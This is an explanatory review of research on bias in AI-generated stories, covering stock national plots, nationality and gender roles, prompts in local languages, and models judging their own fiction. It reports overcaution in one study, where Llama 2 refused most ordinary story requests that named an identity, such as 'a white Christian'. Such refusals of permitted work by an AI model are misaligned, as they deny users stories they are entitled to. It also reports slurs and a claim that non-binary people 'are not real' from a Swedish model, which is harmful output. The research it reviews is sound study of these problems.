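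The heroine of the Norwegian stories is usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin. Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the model presents most countries from an outsider's perspective. It associates fjords with cruises and Disney's *Frozen*, while a local newspaper would mention them in connection with ferries, bridges and salmon farms.

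Rettberg and Wigers call romance "almost absent" but give no count. Violence is rare too. The words "attack", "gun" and "kill" don't appear in the Palestinian stories, although these are the most political in the set. In one, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, the villagers paint murals and hold vigils, and a peace agreement eventually lets them go home. In another, soldiers with raised batons advance on a group of young men, and the story ends with the conflict unresolved. The Israeli stories have vaguer villains, such as masked people who want to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove.

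### Samosas and sandwiches

Someone who asks for a single Ghanaian story will read about elders and dances and has no reason to suspect that a Norwegian story has much the same plot, set beside a fjord. Counting characters would not reveal the similarity either, because it lies in what happens to them. The set has as many Malawian stories as American ones, plenty of heroines and mostly plausible names, so it would look very diverse by the measures used for the half a million American stories.

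*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a country. In *templated localisation*, only the details change. Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket, and both go back to return the extra change they were given. In *holistic localisation*, the events change too. Biren might be a tired driver in Mumbai who turns his auto-rickshaw around to return a passenger's bag.

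Bhatt and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o mini, for children's stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote 120,625 stories, all in English. A classifier could identify the nationality almost perfectly, scoring 0.968 out of 1, compared with 0.005 for guessing. They then masked the words most strongly associated with each country, such as names and places, until the classifier did no better than guessing. This required masking 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini and between 9% and 17% for the other models.

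If the stories share a template, they should look more alike once the local words are removed. Bhatt and colleagues measured this with *Jaccard similarity*, which here is the number of four-word sequences two stories share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Two stories with 500 distinct sequences each, 20 of them shared, would score 20/980, or about 0.02. The results for GPT-4o mini compare stories on the same topic.

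| Pairs of stories | Original text | Local words masked |
|---|---|---|
| For different nationalities | 0.0161 | 0.0206 |
| For the same nationality | 0.0217 | 0.0247 |
| First row as a share of the second | 74% | 83% |

Masking random words raised the similarity less, so deleting text doesn't fully explain the increase. The last row shows that once the local words are masked, a story for an Indian child and one for a Brazilian child are nearly as similar as two stories for Indian children.

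This is good evidence of shared wording but weaker evidence of shared plots. The stories still share only about 2% of their four-word sequences, and some of the repeated phrases contain almost no plot, such as "there lived a young boy named", a version of which appears for all 193 nationalities. Masking 11% of the vocabulary also may not be a small amount. So many stories probably contain tens of thousands of different words, which would mean masking thousands for each country. Those could include words important to the plot, such as "drought" or "goddess".

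Bhatt and colleagues also compared the local words with a list of known stereotypes. For every country, under 2% of GPT-4o mini's words matched. But for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average.

### Is the plot Western?

Rettberg and Wigers started from the hypothesis that a model trained mostly on American text would apply American plots everywhere. Their best evidence is the stories' resemblance to Hallmark films, American television romances known for their fixed formula. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 such films, in which 40% had a heroine who returns to the small town where she grew up. The training data probably includes summaries of these films and self-published romance novels with similar plots.

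Hallmark films centre on a love story, however, and the generated stories lack one. Rettberg and Wigers also compare the Norwegian stories with folktales about Askeladden, a young man who leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom. He doesn't return home to organise a festival, as the protagonists of the generated stories do. This shows that the generated plot isn't the traditional Norwegian one, but old folktales are weak evidence of what Norwegians write now. The study has no baseline of human-written stories from any country.

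The label "Western" doesn't fit the plot's values well. Rettberg and Wigers cite research which found that OpenAI's models default to the self-expression values common in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but the heroine of these stories gives up her city career for her community and its traditions. If a Ghanaian novelist had written that, few readers would call it an American plot. The stories also describe each country as an outsider would, with fjords and olive trees, and this is better evidence of a Western perspective than the plot is.

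Safety training could explain the lack of violence. Rettberg and Wigers point out that developers filter toxic text out of the training data and teach models to refuse requests involving hate, harassment or extremism, which are also common subjects of novels. They suspect that the Palestinian and Israeli stories are bland partly for this reason and partly because a model averages its training text. However, the OpenAI document they cite for the refusals describes o3 and o4-mini, which are different models from GPT-4o mini, and this weakens their evidence. A direct test would give the same prompts to one model before and after its safety training.

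The prompt is a more mundane explanation. A person who asks for "a Norwegian story" seems to want something recognisably Norwegian, and heritage is an obvious theme. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. They generated 50 more stories with no nationality in the prompt. If the heroines of those stories also go home and organise festivals, the nationality isn't responsible, but the paper doesn't describe the plots.

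Bhatt and colleagues requested children's stories on set topics and also got repeated text, but the common phrases are about a child who goes to school and becomes a role model. GPT-4o mini wrote stories for both studies, so its stock plot seems to depend heavily on the prompt.

The *size of the model* could matter too, as GPT-4o mini was cheap even when it was new. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest of its three models wrote generic stories with a limited vocabulary. But larger models are not reliably more varied. In Bhatt and colleagues' test, the smaller of two Llama models needed the most masking, at 17% of the vocabulary, while the larger needed 9%. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* compared stories from ten models with stories people had written for similar prompts on Reddit. The models' stories resembled each other more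 than the human ones did, and the most advanced models especially converged on a generic narrative. Asking a model to avoid certain content did not help much.

Chinese models also write very similar plots. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models continued Chinese novels five times each, and they usually wrote about a hero who sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs. This is nearly the opposite of GPT-4o mini's small-town plot, in which nobody fights and everyone attends a festival. Language models in general probably repeat plots, and the small-town plot is probably the one GPT-4o mini writes when asked for a national story. Whether that plot is itself American remains unproven.

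### Nationality in the supporting role

In Rettberg and Wigers's stories, the protagonist has the named nationality, whereas some of the half a million American stories give a foreign nationality to another character. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South*, a 2025 workshop paper by Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh, examined about 7,300 of the power-laden stories that mention another country. It preceded the larger analysis of foreign characters described earlier. The researchers assumed that the foreign character was always the weaker one, because the prompts gave the stronger role to an American.

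Mexico appeared most often, in 1,345 stories, followed by India (1,098), China (442), the United Kingdom (389) and Russia (371). Nguyen and colleagues calculated each country's representation ratio using the world's population as the baseline, and counted a ratio above 2 as overrepresentation in weaker roles. Sixteen countries passed this threshold, with Mexico's ratio the highest and Ireland's second. Only seven of the sixteen were in the Global South, which the paper defines as the members of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. The Global South was not significantly overrepresented (p = 0.096), and the difference was in the opposite direction.

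The paper presents stronger evidence of omission. Of the 41 countries that appeared less than half as often as their population would predict, about 85% were in the Global South, a significant difference (p = 0.005). The figures for countries that never appeared are much less convincing. The Global South accounts for 68.5% of them, barely more than its 65.4% share of all countries. The paper also reports that African countries make up 25% of the missing countries but only 17.8% of all countries. The 17.8% figure must be too low, because Africa has 54 of the 193 UN members, or 28%. By that measure, African countries were no more likely than others to be missing.

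World population is also a strange baseline for stories about American schools and workplaces. Indonesia has about fifty times as many people as Ireland but a similar number of emigrants in the United States, so even a realistic set of stories would underrepresent Indonesians by that measure.

The kind of story varies with the country mentioned, which is more revealing than these ratios. Nearly all the stories that mention Britain (95.9%) are about relationships, compared with 52.0% of those that mention China and 7.4% of those that mention India. In the relationship stories, 38.7% of British characters and 17.0% of Chinese characters are romantic partners. In one story by ChatGPT 3.5, John throws a dish towel to his British girlfriend, Kate, who laughs and calls him "Yank". In one by ChatGPT 4, another John teaches Deepak, a recent immigrant from India, about coding and American work culture.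 Kate's and Deepak's nationalities go with different roles in an American's story.

### Fathers in sheds

Local detail and fixed roles also appeared together in a South African test from June 2026, described in the news outlet Daily Maverick by Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma, who study higher education. They submitted 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, using 12 names chosen to suggest different genders and racial or ethnic communities. In one prompt, a character gets out of bed. In the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. The earlier comparison of township stories also used South African names and four models, so the two accounts may overlap.

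The stories contain plenty of South African detail, such as a braai (a barbecue) and mothers who ululate, but the parents hardly vary. The father is in his shed, smells of engine oil and almost smiles at the good news, while the mother cries with joy. This held across the chatbots and the characters' races. The one major exception was that the fathers of Black characters had often died or disappeared before the story began.

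The children's roles differed too. McKenna and Tshuma describe one child as a character with a future and the other as a character with a feeling. ChatGPT's Schalk plans his week, his university registration and his membership of the engineering society, while Grok's Nompilo has no plans and feels "a familiar weight in her chest".

Schalk and Nompilo differ in race as well as gender, and different chatbots wrote their stories, so comparing them can't show which factor matters. The article gives no counts to support its claim that the pattern held in the "vast majority" of cases. The 112 prompts covered 12 names, two openings and four chatbots, which allows only about one story per combination. The certificate prompt also mentions the family's reaction, which makes an emotional parent likely but doesn't explain why that parent is the mother.

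The absent fathers in the stories could come from accurate reporting, since many South African children do live apart from their fathers. McKenna and Tshuma object that the pattern repeats an old official account of Black families as broken, which they trace to government reports of 1955 in South Africa and 1965 in the United States. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often fathers are absent in the stories and in South African households.

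The researchers also tried their own names. ChatGPT placed Sioux McKenna in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, where she receives a cryptic text about a secret meeting. When McKenna was logged in to her own account, the same prompt produced a researcher in the South African town of Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea and thinks about a seminar. The New York setting was a default that disappeared once the chatbot had information about the user. Most of the studies described so far sent prompts without such information, so they may overstate how foreign the stories seem to regular users.

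### Asking in the local language

The evidence so far suggests that writing a request in Norwegian or Tamil to avoid the American perspective changes a story's details more reliably than it improves them.

In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four open models write roughly 13,000 stories based on 414 proverbs in 15 languages. For each proverb, they compared a story written from the original with one written from a translation or an equivalent saying. The lesson usually stayed the same, but the characters and events changed. For example, the Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on" led to a story about a desert journey, while the German version led to one about a romance writer who keeps working despite distractions.

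These examples can't show how much of the change is due to language. Alshaalan and colleagues chose them because they had similar meanings but different characters, and two stories from an identical prompt could also have different characters. Their comparison of models is more useful. On a scale where 1 means identical, stories from different models scored between 0.78 and 0.88 for similarity of meaning. Llama's stories from original and translated proverbs scored 0.87, so stories from two different models could be about as similar as stories from one model working in two languages.

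Ouyang and colleagues separated language from nationality, which most studies confuse. They had three small open models write 349,920 children's stories in eight languages and requested every nationality in every language, so a Nigerian child appears in stories written in Japanese as well as English. Qwen associated each gender with similar traits across most languages, while the larger Llama model's associations in English had little in common with those in several other languages. Both models associated girls with words about caring and community in all eight languages. These results concern how the stories describe children, not their plots.

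The most direct test of local traditions is very small. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude and Gemini for 54 texts in three Indian traditions: an oral epic from Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. A program scored how closely each text resembled authentic examples. Texts requested in English scored higher than those requested in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The scores were 0.730 versus 0.468 for the epic, 0.616 versus 0.504 for the Tamil poetry and 0.665 versus 0.393 for the folk tales.

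The measurement was biased in favour of English, which weakens what looks like a strong case for using it. The authentic examples were English translations, and the program that compared them with the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali texts was trained mainly on English, so even a perfect Bengali folk tale might have scored badly. Rathore acknowledges the problem and proposes using examples in the original languages. Translating the generated texts into English before scoring them would be a simpler first check.

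For *TALES* (2025), people from across India marked more than 2,900 cultural misrepresentations in 540 generated stories. According to Rathore's summary, 88% of the stories contained at least one, and the error rate was higher in Indian languages with less text available for training. The English stories contained more culturally specific detail, but it was not more accurate. The models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions about the same cultural content in English and about 60% in Indian languages, which suggests that they often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it when writing stories.

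None of these studies tests whether the small-town plot, in which the heroine goes home to organise a festival, also appears in other languages. *CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026), a collection of 25,920 film synopses written by two small models in English and French, was made for such comparisons. Its first results only cover gender, such as the tendency to make detectives men and journalists women. Rettberg and Wigers may already have suitable stories, because many of their Danish stories came back in Danish and most of their French ones in French, even though the prompt was always in English. Comparing these with the Danish and French stories in English would show whether the plot changes with the language.

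## Stories in which the expected bias is absent or reversed

Some researchers have found less bias in generated stories than in stories people wrote, or a bias opposite to the one they expected. Most of this evidence concerns gender, and it doesn't always extend to sexuality or race.

### One premise for people and models

*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compares stories that people and GPT models wrote from the same premise. In June 2019, 250 American users of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, continued a story in which a human creates an artificial human. The creator falls in love with the creation in half of the prompts, and somebody else does in the other half. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 40 stories from the same prompts. The prompts did not specify anyone's gender, but their premise is that of the ancient myth of Pygmalion, in which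 a man falls in love with the woman he has made, and most later versions keep those roles.

The GPT stories followed male and heterosexual defaults less often than the human-written stories did. A quarter of the GPT stories had a female creator, compared with 10% of the human ones, and 12.5% had a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3%.

GPT-4 wrote all ten of the same-sex relationships, which is where Pohl's one-in-four figure comes from, and made 21 of its 40 creators women. GPT-3.5 wrote no same-sex couples, although it left many characters without a gender. A model that wrote same-sex couples at the human rate would still produce none in 40 stories about 5% of the time, but the GPT-3.5 result is consistent with the straight couples that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote for the Brazilian researchers.

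GPT-4's result is an exception to the pattern of straight couples. The premise may partly explain it, since every GPT story dealt with how unconventional the relationship was, and many ended with a moral that suits a same-sex couple, such as "love knows no boundaries". In the half a million American stories, which included ordinary dates, fewer than 3% of romantic couples were not a man and a woman. ChatGPT 4 was one of five models in that audit, so its own share can't have exceeded 15% even if the other four wrote no such couples. Beguš's stories were also not fully independent, because one continued the polyamorous plot of the story before it even though Beguš had opened a new chat.

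None of the GPT stories mentioned race, ethnicity or a national culture. The human-written stories rarely did either, but in a questionnaire afterwards, their writers described about 75% of the creators in them as white. When Beguš asked GPT-4 about the characters of one story, it gave Isla an Irish mother and a Japanese father, and Leo, the artificial human, a blend of features from various ethnicities. When asked about another story, it made the scientist Korean and linked this to technological progress in Asia. It made that story's Isla half Irish, for her passionate spirit, and half African, for her "strong resilience".

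These answers don't show that the characters had a particular race when the stories were written. When Beguš pasted a story into a new chat and asked the same question, GPT-4 replied that the story left race to the reader's imagination. The physical descriptions in the stories are better evidence of a default, and they are less diverse than the answers. Beguš quotes four, all of artificial humans. Two have auburn hair, one has golden hair, and the fourth has dark hair and green eyes. Four descriptions are too few to measure a default, but these are closer to the fair-skinned Alex of the Brazilian conversation than to Isla.

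### Doctors, astronauts and carpenters

Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 occupations. An earlier survey had found that people associate half of these occupations with men and half with women, so Spillner expected about as many male protagonists as female ones, whether the model copied, exaggerated or ignored the stereotypes. In a sample of 27 stories per occupation, 1,171 protagonists were women, 609 were men and two had no clear gender.

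| Occupations | People associate them with | Protagonists in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, nanny, hairdresser, florist | Women | All women |
| Doctor, lawyer, dentist, research scientist, astronaut | Men | At least 80% women (97% for doctors) |
| Professor, pilot, chef, executive | Men | 40% to 60% women |
| Carpenter, butcher, bartender, programmer | Men | Even more male than the survey ratings |

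In the stories, women often had jobs that people associate with men, but men rarely had jobs that people associate with women. In 28 of the 33 occupations associated with women, no protagonist was male. Spillner suggests that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training overcorrected the best-known stereotypes, such as the male doctor. Characters in manual jobs were still mostly male, perhaps because fewer people complain about stereotypes in those jobs. Spillner also considers another explanation, that short stories published online already contain many female doctors.

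Models other than GPT-3.5 also wrote mostly about women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o, to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women were typically between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. They made up at least 80% in 35 occupations, and men did in five.

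Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared the order with employment statistics and with the survey of stereotypes. They used *Kendall's tau*, which considers every possible pair of occupations:

*tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs*

For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the stereotypes and 0.54 with actual employment. Ignoring ties, this means about 78% of pairs were in the same order as in the stereotypes and 77% in the same order as in the workforce. Chen and colleagues emphasise that all ten models were closer to the stereotypes, but for GPT-4o the difference is tiny.

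A model can write mostly female characters and still rank occupations stereotypically by their share of women. Suppose, with invented figures, that women are 90% of a model's nurses, 50% of its lawyers and 3% of its carpenters, and that further training multiplies the odds of a woman by ten in every occupation. Women are then 99% of the nurses, 91% of the lawyers and 24% of the carpenters, so most of the characters are women but the order of the occupations is the same. A uniform change like this could explain the results of Chen and colleagues. It probably can't explain Spillner's, because some occupations associated with men switched almost completely to women while others became more male.

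To test whether later training caused the change, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before companies routinely trained models on human preferences. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. This result fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in its size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The direction of the bias also depends on the prompt. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) used stereotypical psychological attributes in its prompts instead of occupations, and male cues outnumbered female ones by 61% to 39%.

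More female characters are not always an improvement. When Gillespie asked four tools for a story about someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook a favourite meal, 195 of the 200 protagonists were women. Even when prompts fix the number of girls and boys, their stories can differ. *Once Upon a Bias* compared 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote from matching prompts for a daughter and a son. The stories for sons had more agency (characters acting and achieving things) and less communion (warmth and care for others).

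### Animals called "it"

More than half of the animals in Finkley and colleagues' stories had no gender, so most of their animal stories showed neither the male default of older models nor the female majority of the occupation stories. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. The last column of the table excludes the ungendered animals.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
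|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Of the animals with a gender, 95% were masculine. More than half of the feminine ones were cats, and only 8 of 3,400 bears were feminine. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language as a safeguard against bias, but argue that it can make the bias worse by leaving almost no female characters.

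The figures clearly show that neutral language can hide a strong masculine default. They are less convincing as evidence that neutrality makes that default worse. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, yet the gender mix among its gendered animals was closest to the human one. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and among the most lopsided. It gave far more animals a gender than the older GPT-4o did, and the additional ones were all masculine.

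It is also unclear whether the models avoided gender on purpose. Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal, while the other gender-neutral stories used "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the pig". Both are ordinary English for an animal, and nearly half of the stories people wrote did the same.

### Identity as an unsuitable subject

Avoidance of gender is easier to recognise when the character is human. In Gillespie's study, AI-generated sketches of a bullied teenager named Riley used "they" in 90 cases, no pronoun or hardly any in 52, "he" in 43 and "she" in 12. ChatGPT mostly used "they", and nearly all the gendered pronouns came from Google's Bard. These tools wrote hardly any queer couples in the same few weeks.

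The care over Riley's pronouns didn't affect the plot. The sketches nearly always explained the bullying, typically by saying that Riley was shy or different, but none attributed it to gender identity, race, class or disability. Five mentioned sexuality, and in two of those Bing copied details from a news report about a real teenager called Riley.

In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) studied refusals by Llama 2. They asked the model for short texts, such as a story about someone going shopping, and replaced "someone" with phrases such as "a Muslim woman". The model refused 3.9% of the requests that named no identity and 55.4% of those that named one. The rate was 9.8% for "a man" and 92.2% for "a white Christian".

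The refusals didn't consistently favour dominant groups. When the prompt named one identity, Llama refused requests about Muslims more often than Christians, but requests about cisgender people more often than transgender people. When the prompt combined race with gender, it refused most often for white men. Devinney and colleagues suggest that people so rarely specify these identities that doing so draws attention to identity itself, a topic the model's safety training had discouraged. A user who asks for a story about someone like themselves and gets a refusal may conclude that their identity is improper.

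Some of the refusals probably came from Llama's standard safety instructions, which the researchers included in some of their tests. But GPT-SW3, a Swedish model without Llama's safety features, wrote stories containing racial slurs, and one of its rare refusals included the claim that non-binary people "are not real". Neither model is ChatGPT, although ChatGPT also refused many of Cheng and colleagues' requests for personas.

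### The charge of bias against white people

In *ChatGPT and Anti-White Bias*, Wroblewski (2023) argued that ChatGPT applied a double standard against white people. The evidence consists of five questions that Wroblewski asked in April 2023 about each of four groups, Black, Asian, Latino and white people. The questions concerned racial pride, whether the group's lives matter, whether it is okay to belong to the group, whether a history month for it is racist, and nationalism.

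ChatGPT's answers differed by racial group. It replied that it was "absolutely okay" to be Black, Asian or Latino, but only "okay" to be white, and added a reminder about privilege. It began with "Yes, absolutely" when asked whether Asian or Latino lives matter. When asked the same about white lives, it criticised the slogan "White Lives Matter" and acknowledged that all human lives have value, but never gave the plain yes that the literal question deserves. ChatGPT also stated that white people had never experienced systemic discrimination because of their skin colour, which is far too sweeping a claim about all of history.

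Other differences are weaker evidence because similarly worded questions aren't necessarily equivalent. "White nationalism" usually refers to a movement for white dominance, so an accurate description of it will be less flattering than one of pan-Asian cooperation, for example. Wroblewski treats the unequal descriptions as bias without showing that the movements are alike.

Wroblewski also recorded only one answer to each question, so nobody can tell which differences would recur. The question about white people always came last in the same chat, after three answers about groups that have faced discrimination, which may have shaped the reply. The wording varied too, since Wroblewski asked whether Black History Month "is" racist but whether White History Month "would" be. The interpretation is one person's, including the suggestion that the missing "absolutely" could be "petty passive aggression".

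None of the questions requested a story, so Gillespie's results are more relevant here, and they partly support Wroblewski. He asked AI tools for news articles about a white man and a Black man who get into a disagreement at a public event. Most of the 159 articles blamed both men equally or neither. When only one man started the disagreement, he was white in 52 articles and Black in 12. When only one was in the wrong, he was white in 22 and Black in one. Gillespie thinks developers may have trained the tools to treat race and violence with particular care.

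In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), Dimgba, Oba and colleagues asked three models for stories about professionals in which every character had an ethnicity. White people were underrepresented among Llama 3.1's managers. When the researchers pointed out the distribution and asked for a reason, Llama replied that it might have been trying to correct a historical imbalance.

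A model can treat whiteness as a delicate subject when a prompt mentions race and still write white characters when the prompt doesn't. Wroblewski's answers are therefore compatible with the many characters named Sarah and John in the American stories.

### Why a correction can miss a default

Defaults are harder to spot than stereotypes because they appear only across many texts, while a stereotype is often visible in one. Suppose a rater compares two answers during training, and one has a male doctor and a female nurse. The rater can recognise the stereotype and choose the other answer. But the rater has no reason to reject a romance between Sofia and Thomas, since there is nothing wrong with one straight couple. After thousands of such choices, the model would write more female doctors without writing fewer straight couples.

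Developers also tend to look for problems that people have already described. Doctors and nurses are a standard example in research on gender bias, so they are an obvious place for a company to start if it wants to improve its results. Finkley and colleagues chose talking animals because they expected developers had not prepared their models for such characters.

When the prompt named no identity, the characters in Llama 2's stories were disproportionately "she", a reversal of the usual male default. But according to Devinney and colleagues, the characters still seemed white, straight and Christian. Every wedding they read about had a bride and a groom, and the most common names were Sarah and John. They based this judgment on close reading and give no count of white or Christian characters.

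These studies examined finished models, so nobody has yet observed selective correction as it happens. Comparing stories from one open model before and after its preference training would test for it directly, as it would for the bland national stories. If the doctors in the stories changed and the couples did not, selective correction would be the likely reason.

### One result against several baselines

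Whether a story collection is biased can depend entirely on the comparison. In the last example below, the batch of stories is invented.

| Result | Baseline | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the creators in the GPT stories are women | People's stories: 10% | More women than expected |
| | Equal shares: 50% | Half as many women as expected |
| 40.6% of the animals are masculine | People's stories: 39.8% | Almost no difference |
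| | Feminine animals in the same stories: 2.2% | A very strong masculine bias |
| 6 of 24 professionals are white | Equal shares for four ethnic groups: 6 | No bias |
| | White share of the American population, 59.3%: about 14 | Fewer than half as many as expected |

Dimgba and colleagues faced this problem when writing a prompt to reduce bias. They avoided the word "unbiased" because a GPT model had explained it in several ways, including "diverse without stereotypes" and "demographically representative". They asked for an "equal and balanced" mix instead, which is clearer but would make white Americans a minority of the professionals.

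The *human fiction* baseline shows whether models are worse than the writers they imitate or replace. Because it reflects those writers' omissions, doubling a very small number of female inventors counts as progress. The comparison also depends on which writers the researcher chooses. Beguš chose amateurs, 56% of them men, who wrote almost four years before the models did.

A *population* baseline makes sense for realistic stories about work, but there are no population data for talking rabbits or people who build androids. *Equal shares* work well for those characters, because no fact about the world makes a talking rabbit more likely to be male. Equal shares work less well for small groups, since few people think half of all fictional couples should be queer.

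None of the 100 love stories ChatGPT wrote for Gillespie was definitely queer, which is too few by any of these standards. At the 7.3% rate of Beguš's human writers, a set of 100 stories would have no same-sex couples only about once in 2,000 attempts. GPT-4's 25% in the stories about artificial humans is far above the human rate and would be too low only if half of all couples should be queer.

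## ChatGPT and its developers as judges of its stories

A default becomes visible only across many stories, which take people a long time to read, so researchers and developers often use a language model to look for bias. Sometimes they use the same model that wrote the stories.

### A hundred synopses

In *Vieses em Histórias Ficcionais no ChatGPT*, the Brazilian researchers Ribeiro, Siqueira and de Bayser tested whether ChatGPT could find bias in its own fiction. With advice from two screenwriters, they wrote an English prompt for a synopsis of up to 500 words with a theme, a setting, a plot, a genre and characters who develop. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 100 synopses, then read each one and listed any bias concerning race, religion, politics, gender or sexual orientation. For each bias, it had to give the phrase containing it and a justification.

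The researchers tried two prompts for this second step. Both told the model to answer as a specialist, and the more detailed one also defined the types of bias, gave examples and divided the task into steps.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of the five requested types | 175 | 418 |
| Findings of other types | 79 | 7 |
| Number of other types | 17 | 4 |
| All findings per synopsis | 2.54 | 4.25 |

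The model strayed from its task much less often with the detailed prompt. With the plain prompt, nearly a third of its findings were of types it had not been asked to look for, such as "professional bias" and the halo effect, compared with less than 2% with the detailed prompt.

The settings may have contributed to the stray answers. For the plain prompt, the researchers used two repetition penalties, which make a word less likely once the model has used it. At the values they chose, a single use cuts a word's odds at least sixfold. This can keep a story from repeating itself, but a judge should be able to repeat a finding, such as racial bias, whenever it applies to more than one sentence.

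The increase from 175 to 418 doesn't show that the detailed prompt found more real bias. Examples of biased phrases suggest that there is bias to find, so the model may report something similar in almost any text. The sample answer in the detailed prompt also came from earlier runs of the same model. The researchers included no synopses they knew to be free of bias, which would have let them measure false alarms, and their only check was a review by experts.

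### How far the experts agreed

Three researchers with more than ten years' experience in technology and the study of bias reviewed a 10% sample of the findings. They saw each phrase and the type of bias the model had assigned to it, and marked whether they agreed, without knowing which prompt had produced the finding. On average, they accepted 56% of the findings from the plain prompt. Most of those they rejected concerned race or gender.

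Percentages of agreement can mislead, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore calculated *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts check ten phrases. Both call five of them biased, both call two harmless, and they disagree about the other three, so the observed disagreement is 0.30. Of their 20 verdicts, 13 are "biased" and 7 are "harmless", so two verdicts drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 13/20 × 7/19, or about 0.48. Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.48, or about 0.37, even though the experts agreed on seven of the ten phrases.

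In the study, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.31 for the plain prompt and 0.41 for the detailed one. Ribeiro and colleagues call both values "fair", which is generous, since Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. The difference between the prompts is also small for a sample of about ten synopses, and Ribeiro and colleagues report no margin of error for it.

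The paper presents these values as agreement between the experts and the model, but this is probably wrong. The model had flagged every phrase in the sample, so its verdict was always "biased". If the experts accepted 56% of those verdicts, alpha between the experts and the model would be about −0.28. The reported values are positive, so they more likely measure how far the experts agreed with each other. In that case, the weak result reflects the task as much as ChatGPT's judgment, because the experts had no shared standard for grading it.

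### Nothing to quote

Requiring the judge to identify a biased phrase is useful because a person can look at the phrase and disagree. But it also limits the judge to what a synopsis contains. Suppose all 100 synopses had a straight couple. One might mention a detective and "his wife". Nothing is wrong with that phrase, and the judge would have no other phrase to cite as evidence that the detective could have had a husband.

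The judge also read one synopsis at a time, so it could not compare a couple with those in the other 99. Ribeiro and colleagues included sexual orientation among their five types of bias, but even a perfect judge could report only what a synopsis expresses about sexuality, such as an insult or a cliché, and not that gay characters were missing from the set.

Language models can still help find omissions if researchers ask them to identify specific details in stories rather than judge whether the stories are biased. In the audit of half a million American stories, a model only extracted names and gendered words, and the researchers did the counting. Rios-Sialer similarly asked model judges whether each nurse's couple was same-sex. Ribeiro and colleagues had asked for descriptions of the characters in their synopses, so they could have done a similar count, but they don't report one.

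### Recognising bias and producing it

GPT-3.5 was also poor at detecting bias that a story did contain. In *The Bias Within*, Alsharabi had it write 400 stories in English and 400 in Arabic, with instructions to make half biased and half unbiased. When GPT-3.5 classified the stories, it was right 53% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and with 800 stories the difference could easily be due to chance.

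Alsharabi also trained GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to do the same task. GPT-2 correctly classified 39 of 40 stories it had not seen, while GPT-3.5 correctly classified 18 of them.

These figures probably understate how well GPT-3.5 could judge the stories. Alsharabi used the original instruction as the correct answer instead of having people rate the stories. If GPT-3.5 wrote a stereotyped story when told to write an unbiased one, later calling that story biased counted as an error. GPT-2's success shows that the two sets of stories differed in some way a program could learn, which might have been a few stock phrases. Still, the biased stories were supposed to contain explicit stereotypes, and a model that can't reliably identify those is unlikely to detect subtler bias.

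A model can also describe a bias correctly and still reproduce it, as ChatGPT did when it apologised for writing straight couples and then wrote another. *Even ChatGPT Says ChatGPT Is Racially Biased*, a 2024 Scientific American article by the clinical psychologist Craig Piers, seems at first to describe a similar case. Piers asked the free version of ChatGPT for brief crime stories using the words "black", "crime", "knife" and "police", and for others using "white" instead of "black". ChatGPT then rated each story from 1 to 5 for how threatening and sinister it was.

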